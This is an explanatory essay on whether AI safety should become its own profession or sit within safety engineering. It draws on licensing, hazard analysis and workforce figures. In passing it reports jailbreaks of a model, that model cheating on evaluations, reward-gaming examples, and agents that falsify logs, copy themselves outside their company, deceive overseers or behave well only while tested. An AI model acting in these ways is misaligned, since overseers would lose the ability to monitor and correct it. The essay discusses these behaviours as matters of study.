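# Should AI Safety Be a Separate Profession or Part of Safety Engineering?

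## What a profession is, and who does AI safety work now

AI safety is work aimed at preventing or reducing harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It includes making AI models behave as their developers intend, testing them for dangerous abilities, studying how they work internally, and designing rules for the companies that build them. The people who do this work come from computer science, mathematics, philosophy, law and many other fields. They share no required training or common professional body, and almost no jurisdiction requires them to have a licence. Safety specialists for aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors work within an older discipline, safety engineering, which has its own methods and standards. Researchers, engineers and lawmakers disagree about whether AI safety belongs inside that discipline, should become a profession of its own, or should take some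 other form.

When a company says its model is safe enough to release, the disagreement bears on who is qualified to make that claim and who decides that they are qualified.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 in 2026 shows how unclear it is who does AI safety work. In late June the White House told the company not to release the model publicly because of concern about its use in cyberattacks. Hashim (2026) wrote in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that the decision reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and that the government had no defined standard for what makes a model safe to release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials would approve access customer by customer in the meantime. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9.

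The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* collected other organizations' views of GPT-5.6. OpenAI described the model's safeguards as strong. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found universal jailbreaks for the model's cyber capabilities within hours. These are ways of prompting that get round a model's safeguards on a whole class of requests. OpenAI said it had dealt with them before the release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that GPT-5.6 cheated more than any other public model it had assessed.

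A company, two White House offices, a foreign government's institute and a nonprofit all made some judgement about the same model. None of their staff had passed an agreed examination in the field, because there isn't one. By contrast, a civil engineer who signs off bridge plans in the United States holds a state licence, which the state can take away.

### Disciplines, professions and licences

A discipline is a community of researchers working on one subject, such as chemistry. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, use the word for any recognisably cohesive community of this sort. They already count AI safety as a discipline, though they find no consensus on which topics belong to it. They explain that the boundary matters because it affects what researchers read, whom they work with, and whom politicians and the public treat as an expert. No law restricts who may work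 in a discipline, so anyone may study chemistry and publish the results.

A profession is an occupation with its own body of knowledge and training, an association and a code of conduct, and it usually has some control over who may practise. Medicine is the standard example. A chemist may know as much as a doctor, but chemists usually have no equivalent of the medical board that can stop a doctor from working.

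Governments and associations control entry to an occupation in several ways, some much stricter than others. Licensing is a legal rule that only approved people or organisations may do certain work. American states, for example, require nurses to hold a licence. Certification is a voluntary credential showing that someone has met a standard, but people without it may still do the work. Many American car mechanics are certified by the National Institute for Automotive Service Excellence, but garages may also employ mechanics who are not. Registration is a duty to be listed with an authority and follow its rules, with little or no test of competence. Someone who opens a café in England must register with the local council and obey food hygiene rules, but does not have to pass a cooking exam.

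People argue about licensing even where it is long established. In 1971 the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare sent Congress a report on the licensing and credentialing of health workers. *Professional Licensure Organizational Behavior and the Public Interest* lists critical articles from the same few years.

A licence can apply to a product, an organisation or a person. Hashim described the hold on GPT-5.6 as the sign of a licensing regime for products, in this case frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A draft bill in the US Congress would license the outside organisations that audit AI developers, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. California law already provides for the state to designate qualified auditors. Professional licensing ordinarily applies to a person. In *Could regulating the creators deliver trustworthy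 AI?*, Ní Fhaoláin and Hines (2020) explain that a regulated profession governs the conduct of individuals, while most regulation governs products or services. A country could therefore have strict rules on AI models and no AI safety profession, or the reverse.

### How occupations become professions

Sociologists have studied how some occupations reach the standing of medicine or law while most do not. In *The Professionalization of Everyone?*, Wilensky (1964) traced the history of eighteen occupations and found a typical order of events. People begin to do the work full time and claim it as theirs. Those concerned about standards then set up a training school, which usually becomes part of a university within two or three decades if it did not begin in one. The teachers and activists form an association, local at first and later national. The occupation then wins legal protection, such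 as a licence or a protected title, and finally adopts a formal code of ethics. Some occupations departed from this order, which Wilensky attributed to power struggles of a kind that all occupations go through.

Sixteen years after the article appeared, Wilensky (1980), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, thought readers had overlooked its most original idea, which concerned the kind of knowledge a profession needs. If the knowledge is too general and vague, laymen feel they already have it. If it is too narrow and specific, it can be reduced to a routine, and long training looks unnecessary. The best basis for a claim to exclusive authority is knowledge between these extremes that combines book learning with what people learn only by practising under supervision. Wilensky expected very few occupations to develop such a basis. Leaders of professional associations kept writing to ask how theirs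 could achieve professional status, but Wilensky declined to advise them.

Wilensky's sequence follows one occupation at a time. The sociologist Andrew Abbott, in *The System of Professions* (1988), thought this left out the main thing, competition between occupations for work. His central term is jurisdiction, an occupation's recognised claim to a kind of problem. A profession claims the right to diagnose, reason about and treat the problem, and it presses that claim before legislators, before the public and in the workplace. When one occupation gains a jurisdiction, another often loses it. For example, people in personal distress once went mainly to the clergy. Neurologists and then psychiatrists took over much of that work, and psychologists and social workers later took some of it from them.

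Such contests can end in several ways. One profession may control all the work, as lawyers do in court. Two may divide it between them, or one may work under the direction of another, as nurses long did under physicians. Abbott also held that abstract knowledge matters most in these contests, because an occupation with a general theory of its problems can redescribe a new problem as a case of something it already handles. The argument over AI safety fits this account fairly well. Safety engineers can describe a dangerous AI model as one more hazardous system, machine learning researchers can describe it as a problem in training, and auditors can treat it as a matter of checking a company's claims. Much depends on whom legislators, employers and the public turn to, so definitions alone cannot settle the dispute.

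### What safety engineers do

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) dates safety engineering to around 1950, when engineers had to deal with the dangers of space flight and some military systems. Safety engineering starts with the hazard, a situation that could cause harm. One of the paper's examples is a syringe pump delivering a drug into a patient's vein at the wrong rate. The risk of a hazard combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. A control is anything that reduces the risk. Engineers may add a second component in case the first fails (redundancy), or give the second a different design so that a single flaw cannot disable both (diversity). They may also build critical parts to a stricter standard, with more checking where a failure would do more damage.

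Engineers do a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm, to find out which controls the system needs. They have several methods, and the syringe pump will show how three of them differ.

Fault tree analysis works from the top down. The engineer writes a hazard at the top of a diagram ("patient receives an overdose"), asks what could cause it, and asks the same about each cause until reaching basic faults such as a stuck valve. Branches are joined by "or" where any one fault is enough, and by "and" where several must happen together. The engineer can then estimate how likely the hazard is. If an overdose requires both the motor control and the alarm to fail, and each fails independently once in 1,000 infusions, the chance of both failing is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. But if a power fault that disables both parts occurs once in 10,000 infusions, the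 chance of an overdose rises to roughly one in 10,000, about a hundred times higher. Engineers call this a common cause failure, and much of the skill in fault tree analysis lies in spotting such links.

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction. The engineer takes each component in turn, lists the ways it can fail, and traces what each failure would do to the whole machine. For example, the engineer checks whether the pump stops or keeps pumping if the flow sensor sticks at its last reading. If a failure would create a hazard by itself, the design has to change.

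System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control. The engineer maps who or what controls each part of a system. In an infusion pump, for example, the nurse sets a rate, the software commands the motor, and a sensor reports back. For each command, the engineer asks when it would be dangerous to give it, omit it, give it too early or too late, stop it too soon, or let it run too long. The method can identify accidents in which no part fails, such as when a nurse enters the previous patient's dose and the pump delivers it as designed. STPA belongs to system safety, the branch of safety engineering that covers the whole system, including people and organisations.

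Car makers now have a similar worry. McDermid and colleagues recount that engineers traditionally assumed a system was safe if it worked as intended, and looked only for failures. Self-driving cars made that assumption hard to keep, and a recent automotive standard covers the safety of the intended function itself.

The engineers who develop a system do much of this analysis, since it takes detailed knowledge of the design. People independent of them then review it, and the more harm the system could do, the more independent the reviewers generally have to be. In many industries the developer also writes a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A regulator may rely on it when deciding whether to approve the system. McDermid and colleagues show why the setting matters with the example of a humanoid robot used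 in two places. In a care home it moves among frail people, so the engineers must limit the force it can use. In a factory the people at risk are likely to be the maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they come near it.

### The work that goes by the name of AI safety

Some safety engineers already work on AI, for instance on the vision systems of self-driving cars. They belong to one of two groups that use the term "AI safety". Francis Rhys Ward, who was moving from one to the other, described both in the University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020). One grew out of safety engineering and deals with practical problems in current and near-term machines. The other is much younger and formed around the question of what happens when AI systems become more capable than people. Ward thought each could learn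 from the other. Most people whom newspapers and governments now call AI safety researchers belong to the younger group or its offshoots, and their work falls roughly into four kinds.

Alignment researchers try to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Developers commonly have people compare a model's answers, then train the model towards the ones they prefer. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that this is useful because people often find it easier to judge an answer than to write a good one. Judging gets harder as models come to draw on more knowledge than their judges have, so researchers have proposed methods such as debate, in which a second AI system attacks the first one's answer and a human decides which system won.

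Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model to try to explain and predict its behaviour. They do so partly because a model that deceives its testers may pass every behavioural test. Evaluators run those tests to find out whether a model can, for example, give instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They also do "red-teaming", in which they pose as malicious users and try to make the model misbehave. Governance researchers work on the rules that companies and governments should adopt, and some try to forecast how the technology will develop.

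The balance among these has shifted quickly. *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorted safety papers by topic and found that work on understanding models fell from 56% of papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while work on attacking, defending and constraining models rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of ideal decision-makers, fell from 18% to under 1%. The 2020 shares probably rest on a few dozen papers, so the exact figures mean little, but the direction is clear enough, and the shift followed the arrival of chatbots with very many users. A syllabus fixed in 2020 would have given a lot of space to subjects that few people in the field now publish on.

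AI companies do a large part of the work. Outside them, the UK AI Security Institute and nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research test models, while groups such as Encode press for state laws, as Rodriguez said on a careers podcast in November 2026 (*It's still up to us in 2027*). Universities have research groups too. Far more people move from universities to companies than the other way, and they are no longer only computer scientists. Hashim's newsletter reported in June that several well-known economists and philosophers had left academic posts for Google DeepMind and the Anthropic Institute. It added that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as a typical American professor in such fields.

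### How many people do it

Nobody keeps a register of people working on AI safety, so every figure is an estimate. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the number of people working full time to reduce risks from advanced AI at a few dozen in 2017 and more than a thousand in 2025. The 2025 figure is the most careful public estimate. It is based on a list of about 70 technical organisations and 45 others, found mostly by web search, with an estimate of the full-time staff at each. The total was roughly 600 people in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and related work.

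That total is almost certainly too low for today. It covered people at organisations known for AI safety, so it missed many academics. Its list of technical organisations lacked many Chinese groups, and it included very few staff at the large companies. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a reprint of a March 2026 Bloomberg column by Parmy Olson, reports a higher number for the large companies. Olson asked the business intelligence firm Glass.ai to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373 among more than 11,000 employees, or a little over 3%. The 2025 count included about 105 people at the first three companies, and replacing them with Glass.ai's figure would raise the total to nearly 1,400.

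Glass.ai counted broadly, including people on temporary fellowships and outsiders who report bugs for a reward. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic nonetheless called its figures too low and declined to supply their own, while xAI did not reply. Anthropic, which had 119 safety staff by this count, objected that safety is part of the work of all its main teams. This objection bears on whether AI safety is a profession, because an outsider cannot count the members of an occupation that their employer regards as part of everyone's job.

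The 80,000 Hours guide also reports that BlueDot Impact, which runs short courses on AI safety, has taught more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now have full-time jobs in the field. One small course provider can hardly have trained almost everyone in the field, so either the field is much larger than 1,100 people or BlueDot defines AI safety jobs more loosely. A reply in the comments on Benjamin Todd's newsletter put the number working on misalignment at "thousands rather than tens of thousands", based on familiarity with the organisations rather than a formal count. The low thousands seems the best estimate for late 2026. New employers also keep appearing. In September, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* advertised a Mathematical AI Safety Institute, founded by the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman, which hoped to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and as many as 100 by September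 2027.

### How people get in

Some people enter AI safety with a doctorate in machine learning or a related subject, the usual route into research. Many now come through fellowships, which place them with an experienced researcher for a few months. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that such programmes will train about 2,000 research fellows in 2026, compared with about 300 for other roles. According to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory for people outside the usual hiring channels, most of the programmes it lists ask for neither a doctorate nor earlier publications in machine learning.

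The companies also train people. OpenAI's pilot *Safety Fellowship* is open to outside researchers, engineers and practitioners, and Anthropic runs a paid residency of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders. China has far fewer openings. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* describes an underfunded doctoral track and a handful of posts, with no established career path beyond them.

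What a fellow learns depends on the mentor. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg collected the projects offered at four of these programmes to see what the field is training people to do. Each project reflects what a senior researcher is working on, and together the projects are the closest thing the field has to a curriculum. It is also hard to establish what fellows do afterwards, because AI safety has no register like the one a medical school can use to look up its graduates. *Where do AI safety fellows go*, a study of about 600 alumni, had to rely on those who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, perhaps a third to a half of the total, and on its author's judgement of who now worked in AI safety.

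Employers look at what applicants have made. Rodriguez advised newcomers to take an online course, then write and build side projects, because organisations treat these as evidence of competence. One colleague got a job at 80,000 Hours after building, without being asked, a website that matched people with AI safety roles. This is a sensible way to hire in a young field, but it leaves each employer to decide alone what competence means and gives outsiders such as regulators and courts nothing to check.

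AI safety is near the beginning of Wilensky's sequence. People do the work full time and have set up training, most of it outside universities. The field has not yet reached the later steps, which are a national association with real standing, legal protection and a code of ethics that binds its members. People in and around the field disagree about whether it should.

Some people see AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, whose practitioners should learn and apply that discipline's methods. Others want a separate profession drawn from many fields, because they think the harms of AI extend well beyond what engineers are trained to study. A third group would build the profession around outside evaluators, who would test models and examine developers' safety practices much as auditors examine a company's accounts. A fourth would make the people who build AI responsible for its safety.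 Ní Fhaoláin and Hines, for example, propose an accredited "AI Architect" who would have to certify a product before the company could call it trustworthy.

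## The case for treating AI safety as safety engineering

People who would put AI safety inside safety engineering argue that serious accidents usually come from interactions among machines, people, organisations and incentives, and rarely from a single broken part. Safety engineers have spent decades developing methods and institutions for this problem. AI models do harm inside the same kinds of systems, such as roads, hospitals and welfare offices. They conclude that a field that invents its own idea of safety will repeat mistakes engineers have already made, and that the public will be harmed as a result.

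### Accidents in which every part works

The argument owes most to Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT who developed the STPA method of hazard analysis. Leveson holds that safety is a property of a whole system, so inspecting the parts one at a time cannot establish it. In *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, Leveson (2024) urged engineers to shift from preventing component failures to enforcing limits on what the whole system may do. Software and autonomy cause accidents that older methods of analysis do not reveal. Leveson therefore does not defend safety engineering as it stands, and the case for making AI safety part of the discipline is best read as a case for joining her reformed version of it.

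*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws seven lessons for AI from Leveson's work. One of its examples is the death of Joshua Brown in Florida in 2016, when his Tesla, on "Autopilot", did not brake for a truck crossing the highway. US investigators found that both drivers had made errors, but also that the car's design let a driver stop paying attention for long periods. The automated system could not identify a crossing truck, but Tesla had not designed it to, so an engineer who checked each part against its specification might have found nothing wrong.

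In Leveson's scheme, anything that controls a process, whether a person, a program or an agency, needs a goal that includes safety limits, a way to act, a way to observe the results, and an accurate model of the process. Dobbe applies the scheme to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. A risk classification system played a part. Officials could act on the system's output, but its inputs were illegitimate. Nobody's model of the process covered what a false accusation would do to a household, and no safeguard limited the damage. Many families fell deep into debt and lost their homes. With a more accurate classifier, the authorities would have wrongly accused fewer families, but those families would have been just as helpless. An engineer who had listed "an innocent family loses its income" as a hazard would have looked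 for a control, and Dobbe names an obvious one, a proper legal route for contesting the verdict.

The first full International AI Safety Report, a survey of the risks of general-purpose AI with contributions from 96 experts, defined the safety of an AI system mainly by whether it avoids harmful outputs. Dobbe (2025) objected in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that this confuses safety with reliability. A facial recognition system that never makes a mistake can do serious harm when a government uses it to persecute a minority. Weather forecasts for aviation are often wrong, yet flying remains safe because crews receive fresh measurements and train for sudden changes.

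Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, makes a related distinction between safety and alignment. To a safety engineer, alignment is a requirement, a statement of what a system should do. Khlaaf (2023) points out in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that a system can meet its requirements and still hurt people. For example, a delivery robot required to take the fastest route can do so and still knock over a pedestrian. On this view, solving alignment completely would still leave most of the safety engineer's work to do. The distinction is clearest for tools with a narrow job and less clear for an AI agent that chooses its own steps, because "do not deceive the people supervising you" is both a statement of what its makers intend and a limit of the kind Leveson wants engineers to enforce.

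Khlaaf's practical proposal is to borrow a step from the engineering of self-driving cars. Before analysing hazards, engineers define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as motorways in daylight without snow. They then usually divide the domain into scenarios and analyse the hazards and risks of each, as the machine learning researcher Thomas Dietterich describes in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (2025). A general-purpose chatbot has no such domain, so engineers can't finish listing its hazards. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, and that hospitals or power grids would often do better with a simpler model or no AI at all. If safety engineers took charge of AI safety on these terms, they would sometimes tell companies that a product should not exist in its present form.

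### What a new field would have to relearn

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make the fullest recent statement of the case in *Unsafe at any AUC*. (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy.) They reject the idea that AI is so alien that researchers must rebuild the concept of safety for it. As evidence, they cite disasters whose causes they also see in the software industry. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that the rubber seals could fail in the cold, but the organisation never brought that knowledge together. In the same decade, the Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine, killed and injured several patients while overconfident operators and regulators discounted the early incidents.

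The Boeing 737 MAX is the closest parallel to current AI practice. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem had already performed well on a military tanker. The subsystem worked differently on the MAX, Boeing did not explain the differences to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. AI developers make a similar inference when they test a model in one setting and release it into many others. Kroll and colleagues also describe a healthcare model that used patients' past costs to measure how ill they were. American hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated how much care those patients needed, and its developers missed this even though they had worried about bias.

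Kroll and colleagues recommend senior posts for safety staff, rewards for habitual critics, and serious self-examination after near misses. These are sensible remedies, but NASA and Boeing already employed many safety engineers. The disasters are therefore evidence both that organisations need safety engineering and that they can ignore it. Ordinary air travel makes a better case for the discipline. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) cites a fatality risk in 2022 of 0.11 per million flights on commercial jets. At that rate, a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

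Safety engineering also has a way of asking how safe is safe enough. During the Cold War, the American nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr proposed that the risk from nuclear power should never exceed the risks people accept in everyday life, which Starr put at about 100 deaths a year per million people. Starr thought that in a democracy, engineers should measure the risk, and the public and its representatives should decide how much to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of taking over that decision. They call it "safety revisionism" when developers borrow terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming", change what they mean, and leave out the agreed threshold that made them meaningful. The White House had no such threshold to apply when it held back GPT-5.6. Engineers cannot set one by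 themselves, but under safety engineering someone would at least have to state it.

### Extreme risks and the missing engineers

Supporters of this position disagree about catastrophic risks from future AI. Kroll and colleagues refuse to treat AI as a disaster in itself and think talk of hypothetical inventions distracts from systems already in use. Others apply Leveson's methods to those risks. One did so at the UK AI Security Institute in 2024 and later described the approach in *Engineering a safer world*, an essay named after Leveson's best-known book. The essay treats loss of control over AI as a gradual failure at several levels, from the company running an AI agent up to regulators and courts. The analyst asks how each level observes, understands, decides and acts. For example, a company watches its agents through logs, so it can no longer see what an agent is doing if the agent falsifies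 the logs or copies itself to a computer outside the company. A regulator may receive good information but lack the staff to understand it.

The essay also points out that an AI agent, unlike older hazards such as a leaking valve, can deceive or lobby the people and institutions meant to control it. Some of the work therefore looks more like defending against an opponent than preventing accidents. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) offers a similar framework to safety practitioners who are already responsible for AI systems.

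Few safety engineers work on frontier AI. In 2026 a systems safety engineer who also campaigns on existential risk asked publicly why. AI organisations had been seriously sceptical of the engineer's methods and preferred techniques from computer science. The engineer argued that lengthy testing and a published responsible scaling policy would not persuade anyone to accept a new type of reactor. The engineer left open whether the methods fail to scale, whether safety engineers have explained them badly, or whether "safety" at AI companies still means testing what models can do. The engineer also partly blamed fellow safety engineers, many of whom underestimate how new the alignment problem is or refuse to take AI risk seriously at all.

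The two groups are closer than these complaints suggest. Dan Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, places AI safety within safety engineering and recommends Leveson's book to students, although Kroll and colleagues cite a 2021 paper he wrote with others as an example of reinventing safety. John McDermid, a safety engineer at the University of York, is one of the many co-authors of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the successor to the report that Dobbe criticised. In July the research organisation FAR.AI brought together nearly 200 people from AI companies, universities and governments. Its account, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), describes people in AI safety trying to make their field more like an engineering discipline, with much still to do.

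*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers and concluded that AI safety research naturally extends older safety practice. For instance, work on keeping a learning agent within limits resembles control theory, and work on making models robust resembles reliability engineering. The review's method favoured this result, because it searched mainly for peer-reviewed papers, ended the search in November 2023, and left out the online forums where alignment researchers do much of their arguing. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy data and outliers, which is reliability work, and Dobbe's main objection is that reliability is not the same as safety. The review is good evidence that the fields share mathematics, but weaker evidence on whether AI researchers think about whole systems.

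### How existing institutions would take on AI

Making AI safety part of safety engineering would not require a new profession. In Britain, for example, the engineering institutions that assess candidates for the protected title of Chartered Engineer could count experience with AI systems towards it. Societies for safety practitioners could write guidance and run courses on AI, as they have for other new technologies. Licensing could also come through safety engineering, since Leveson's account of system safety, which Dobbe quotes, already includes the "certification and licensing of critical employees and systems".

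If AI safety were treated as safety engineering, employers would extend to it the competence rules they already follow. IEC 61508, the general international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, requires organisations to ensure that people with safety duties are competent to perform them. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) divides a safety engineer's competence into five dimensions, including knowledge of such standards, and argues that no single professional is strongest in all of them. Companies therefore need teams whose members cover one another's gaps, and a machine learning specialist could join such a team without first becoming a safety engineer. In *WIP*, Vonderhaar, Towhidnejad and Ochoa (2026) propose a similar extension for software engineers, adding AI literacy and AI development to an existing model of what they should be able to do.

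Standards bodies would add AI one industry at a time, as they did when they adapted the general rules of IEC 61508 to cars and railways. The car industry is furthest along with AI. Its main standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in a vehicle's electronics, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when the electronics work as designed. A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, extends both to AI. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) shows the method on a modest example, a model that estimates the charge left in a car's battery. The engineers first determine which parts of the system ISO 26262 still covers, then write separate safety requirements for the AI component.

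According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the new ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into a target for the AI component, such as a maximum error rate. That groundwork does not exist for cars that drive themselves in some conditions and hand back to the driver in others. So even in the industry with the most developed standards, engineers cannot yet derive this target.

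Universities would train people in both AI and safety engineering. York's SAINTS centre plans to train 60 doctoral students in a programme that combines AI and safety science with philosophy, law and social science. The National Academies committee called for graduate courses that combine machine learning with systems safety. One of its members suggested in *Making machine learning safer in high stakes settings* that companies retrain their existing engineers.

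However, the committee found that the two communities differ in methods, standards and culture, and that the work requires "a new engineering discipline" drawing on both rather than simple absorption. The best image recognition model it cites is right 97% of the time on a standard test, while a safety-critical system may be allowed one error in a billion. Taken at face value, the model errs about 30 million times too often. Better training alone will not close that gap, so engineers have to add safeguards around the model, such as radar or making the system slow down when the model is unsure. They can do this only if they understand how such models fail, and few safety engineers have learned that. Khlaaf adds that some of their favourite tools, including fault trees, are designed for random failures of parts and transfer badly to AI.

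### Where safety engineering would stop

The most awkward question for this position is how many kinds of harm safety engineers can take on. They have traditionally dealt with death, injury, and property damage, and more recently with environmental damage. Habli and McDermid (2024), two of the discipline's leading figures at York, asked whether their colleagues could also address the social and moral harms of AI. Their article, *AI Safety*, appeared in the newsletter of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a society for practitioners.

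Habli and McDermid tested several possible boundaries for safety engineering on realistic cases. The traditional boundary covers little beyond cases like a self-driving car that misreads stop signs and crashes. A slightly wider one adds a health screening system that works less well for patients with dark skin, since the result is still physical harm. A third adds software that weakens trust in doctors' judgement and so leads directly to worse treatment. They preferred a still wider boundary that includes indirect causes, such as fake news that erodes confidence in independent regulators, but keeps physical, psychological and environmental harm as the core concern. A sentencing system that treats defendants differently by race and AI-generated content that undermines confidence in an election fit badly even within that boundary. They feared that taking on every ethical, political and economic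 harm would overwhelm the discipline's methods.

*Risk of What?* (2025), by Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues including Habli and McDermid, sets a firmer limit on what counts as safety. It would treat psychological harm as important in itself, partly because of what regulators learned from social media, but would leave out systemic harms such as discrimination and the erosion of democracy. Engineers can identify and measure a physical injury, and almost everyone agrees that it is bad, but neither is true of a weakened democracy. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, by Fearnley and Habli, argues that the word "safety" is already used too broadly in discussions of AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini report that Laura Weidinger and colleagues take a wider view, regarding both AI ethics and AI safety as parts of a broad "sociotechnical" safety engineering. The National Academies committee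 took a narrower one, considering only physical harm and leaving out chatbots.

A narrow boundary would still include much of today's AI safety work. An engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes control would kill people, so both fall within the traditional meaning of harm. Malicious use fits less easily because safety engineers have usually left deliberate attacks to security specialists, but Habli and McDermid say that hazard analysis must now cover those too. The boundary would mostly exclude research on discrimination, misinformation and concentrated economic power. Habli and McDermid did not claim that work for their own discipline, and they left open whether to widen safety engineering or create a new interdisciplinary profession of AI safety.

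## The case for a separate, interdisciplinary profession

Some people want a separate profession partly because of discrimination and damage to elections, harms that Habli and McDermid were reluctant to include in safety engineering. Another reason is that much accepted AI safety research isn't engineering. If an engineering institution set the entry requirements, it could exclude the people who do that research.

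### Two definitions of the field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini give the most careful version of this argument, asking which definition of AI safety would be best. Under their answer, the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems, regardless of the type of harm or the method. A study of racial bias in hiring software qualifies, as does a theoretical paper on machines not yet built. Work on how AI could enable new forms of political representation does not qualify, because it aims to provide a benefit rather than reduce harm.

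The rival view, which they call the Engineering Conception, makes AI safety a branch of safety engineering. If this meant only that both fields try to prevent harm, it would be the Safety Conception under another name. To say anything more, they argue, it must make two claims:

(a) safety engineering has a distinctive set of methods; and

(b) work counts as AI safety to the extent that it applies those methods to AI.

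Plenty of current research passes this test. Studying how a learning system exploits a badly written reward, for example, is very like hazard analysis. But condition (b) excludes other work that people in the field have long regarded as central, because that work doesn't recognisably use an engineer's methods. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that machines with very different goals would all have reasons to gather resources, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Others have tried to estimate the risk from machines that seek power, or asked which values an AI system should follow and whether a system that obeyed strict moral rules would be safe. Researchers have also proposed that governments license models according to how much computing was used to train them.

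Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a good definition should explain why the recognised projects belong together and should help to reduce harm. The list of work that the Engineering Conception excludes counts heavily against it on the first standard. To apply the second, they imagine one research community that ranks projects purely by how much harm they are likely to prevent, and another that also requires engineering methods. They expect the community without this requirement to do better, because the other rejects useful projects before assessing how much harm they could prevent.

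This second argument is weaker than it looks. It would count against any restriction, because a community that ranks all projects correctly can't do worse than one that ranks only some of them. But real funders don't know how much harm a project will prevent, so they look for signs of quality, such as a method's long record in aviation. Safety engineers can also answer the first argument. Many of them say only that AI researchers should learn from engineering, a milder claim that Harding and Kirk-Giannini set aside. Leveson's system safety already covers regulators and laws, so a scheme for licensing models may well fit inside it, though the philosophical work is much harder to fit in.

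### From a field to a profession

Harding and Kirk-Giannini are arguing about a research field. They recommend that researchers on social and catastrophic harms publish in the same places, that AI companies not keep separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that funders support projects that never mention catastrophe. Someone could accept all of this and still want a chartered safety engineer to approve every AI product.

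An argument for a separate profession has to show three more things. First, its members must apply their knowledge to particular cases in which other people rely on their judgment, such as whether a model is safe to release. A philosopher writing about instrumental convergence doesn't do this. Second, they must share some knowledge that a school can teach and an examiner can test. The Safety Conception doesn't supply this knowledge, because it unites the field by an aim, which an examiner can't test. Doctors also share an aim, but they have all studied anatomy and treated patients under supervision. Third, the new profession must be able to do the work better than the existing professions could by cooperating.

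Supporters of a new profession make two main arguments. The first is that AI is a new kind of object, which needs its own body of knowledge. The second is that the work draws on too many fields for any existing profession to cover it.

### A new kind of object

Engineers specify what a valve or a flight computer should do and then build it to match, whereas language model developers choose the data and the training method. Most of the model's behaviour then emerges from training without anyone specifying it. Fearnley and Habli contrast this with the systems on which safety engineers formed their ideas. Those systems mostly followed fixed rules, and in a nuclear plant, for example, engineers understood the causes of failure well and could set clear thresholds for it.

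Training can also produce the wrong goal. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) lists some early cases. A vision system meant to recognise tanks learned to distinguish the photographs' backgrounds instead. A game-playing program paused the game to avoid losing. In a football simulation, a program kept touching the ball to collect credit for possession.

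An engineer could reasonably call these bad specifications, which are nothing new. The argument is stronger for AI agents that pursue goals over many steps with little supervision. Harding and Kirk-Giannini hold that the harms from such agents have no analogue in traditional safety engineering. Unlike a corroded pipe, an agent with its own goal may have a reason to behave well during a test and differently afterwards, and some models can already detect when they are being tested. The tester then has to work out what goal the system is pursuing, which calls for interpretability research and some theory of how agents reason and deceive.

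Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also see a difference in the consequences of failure. Software companies release nearly finished programs to volunteers, who report the bugs. That would be a bad way to test a superintelligent system, since a single failure might leave no chance of recovery.

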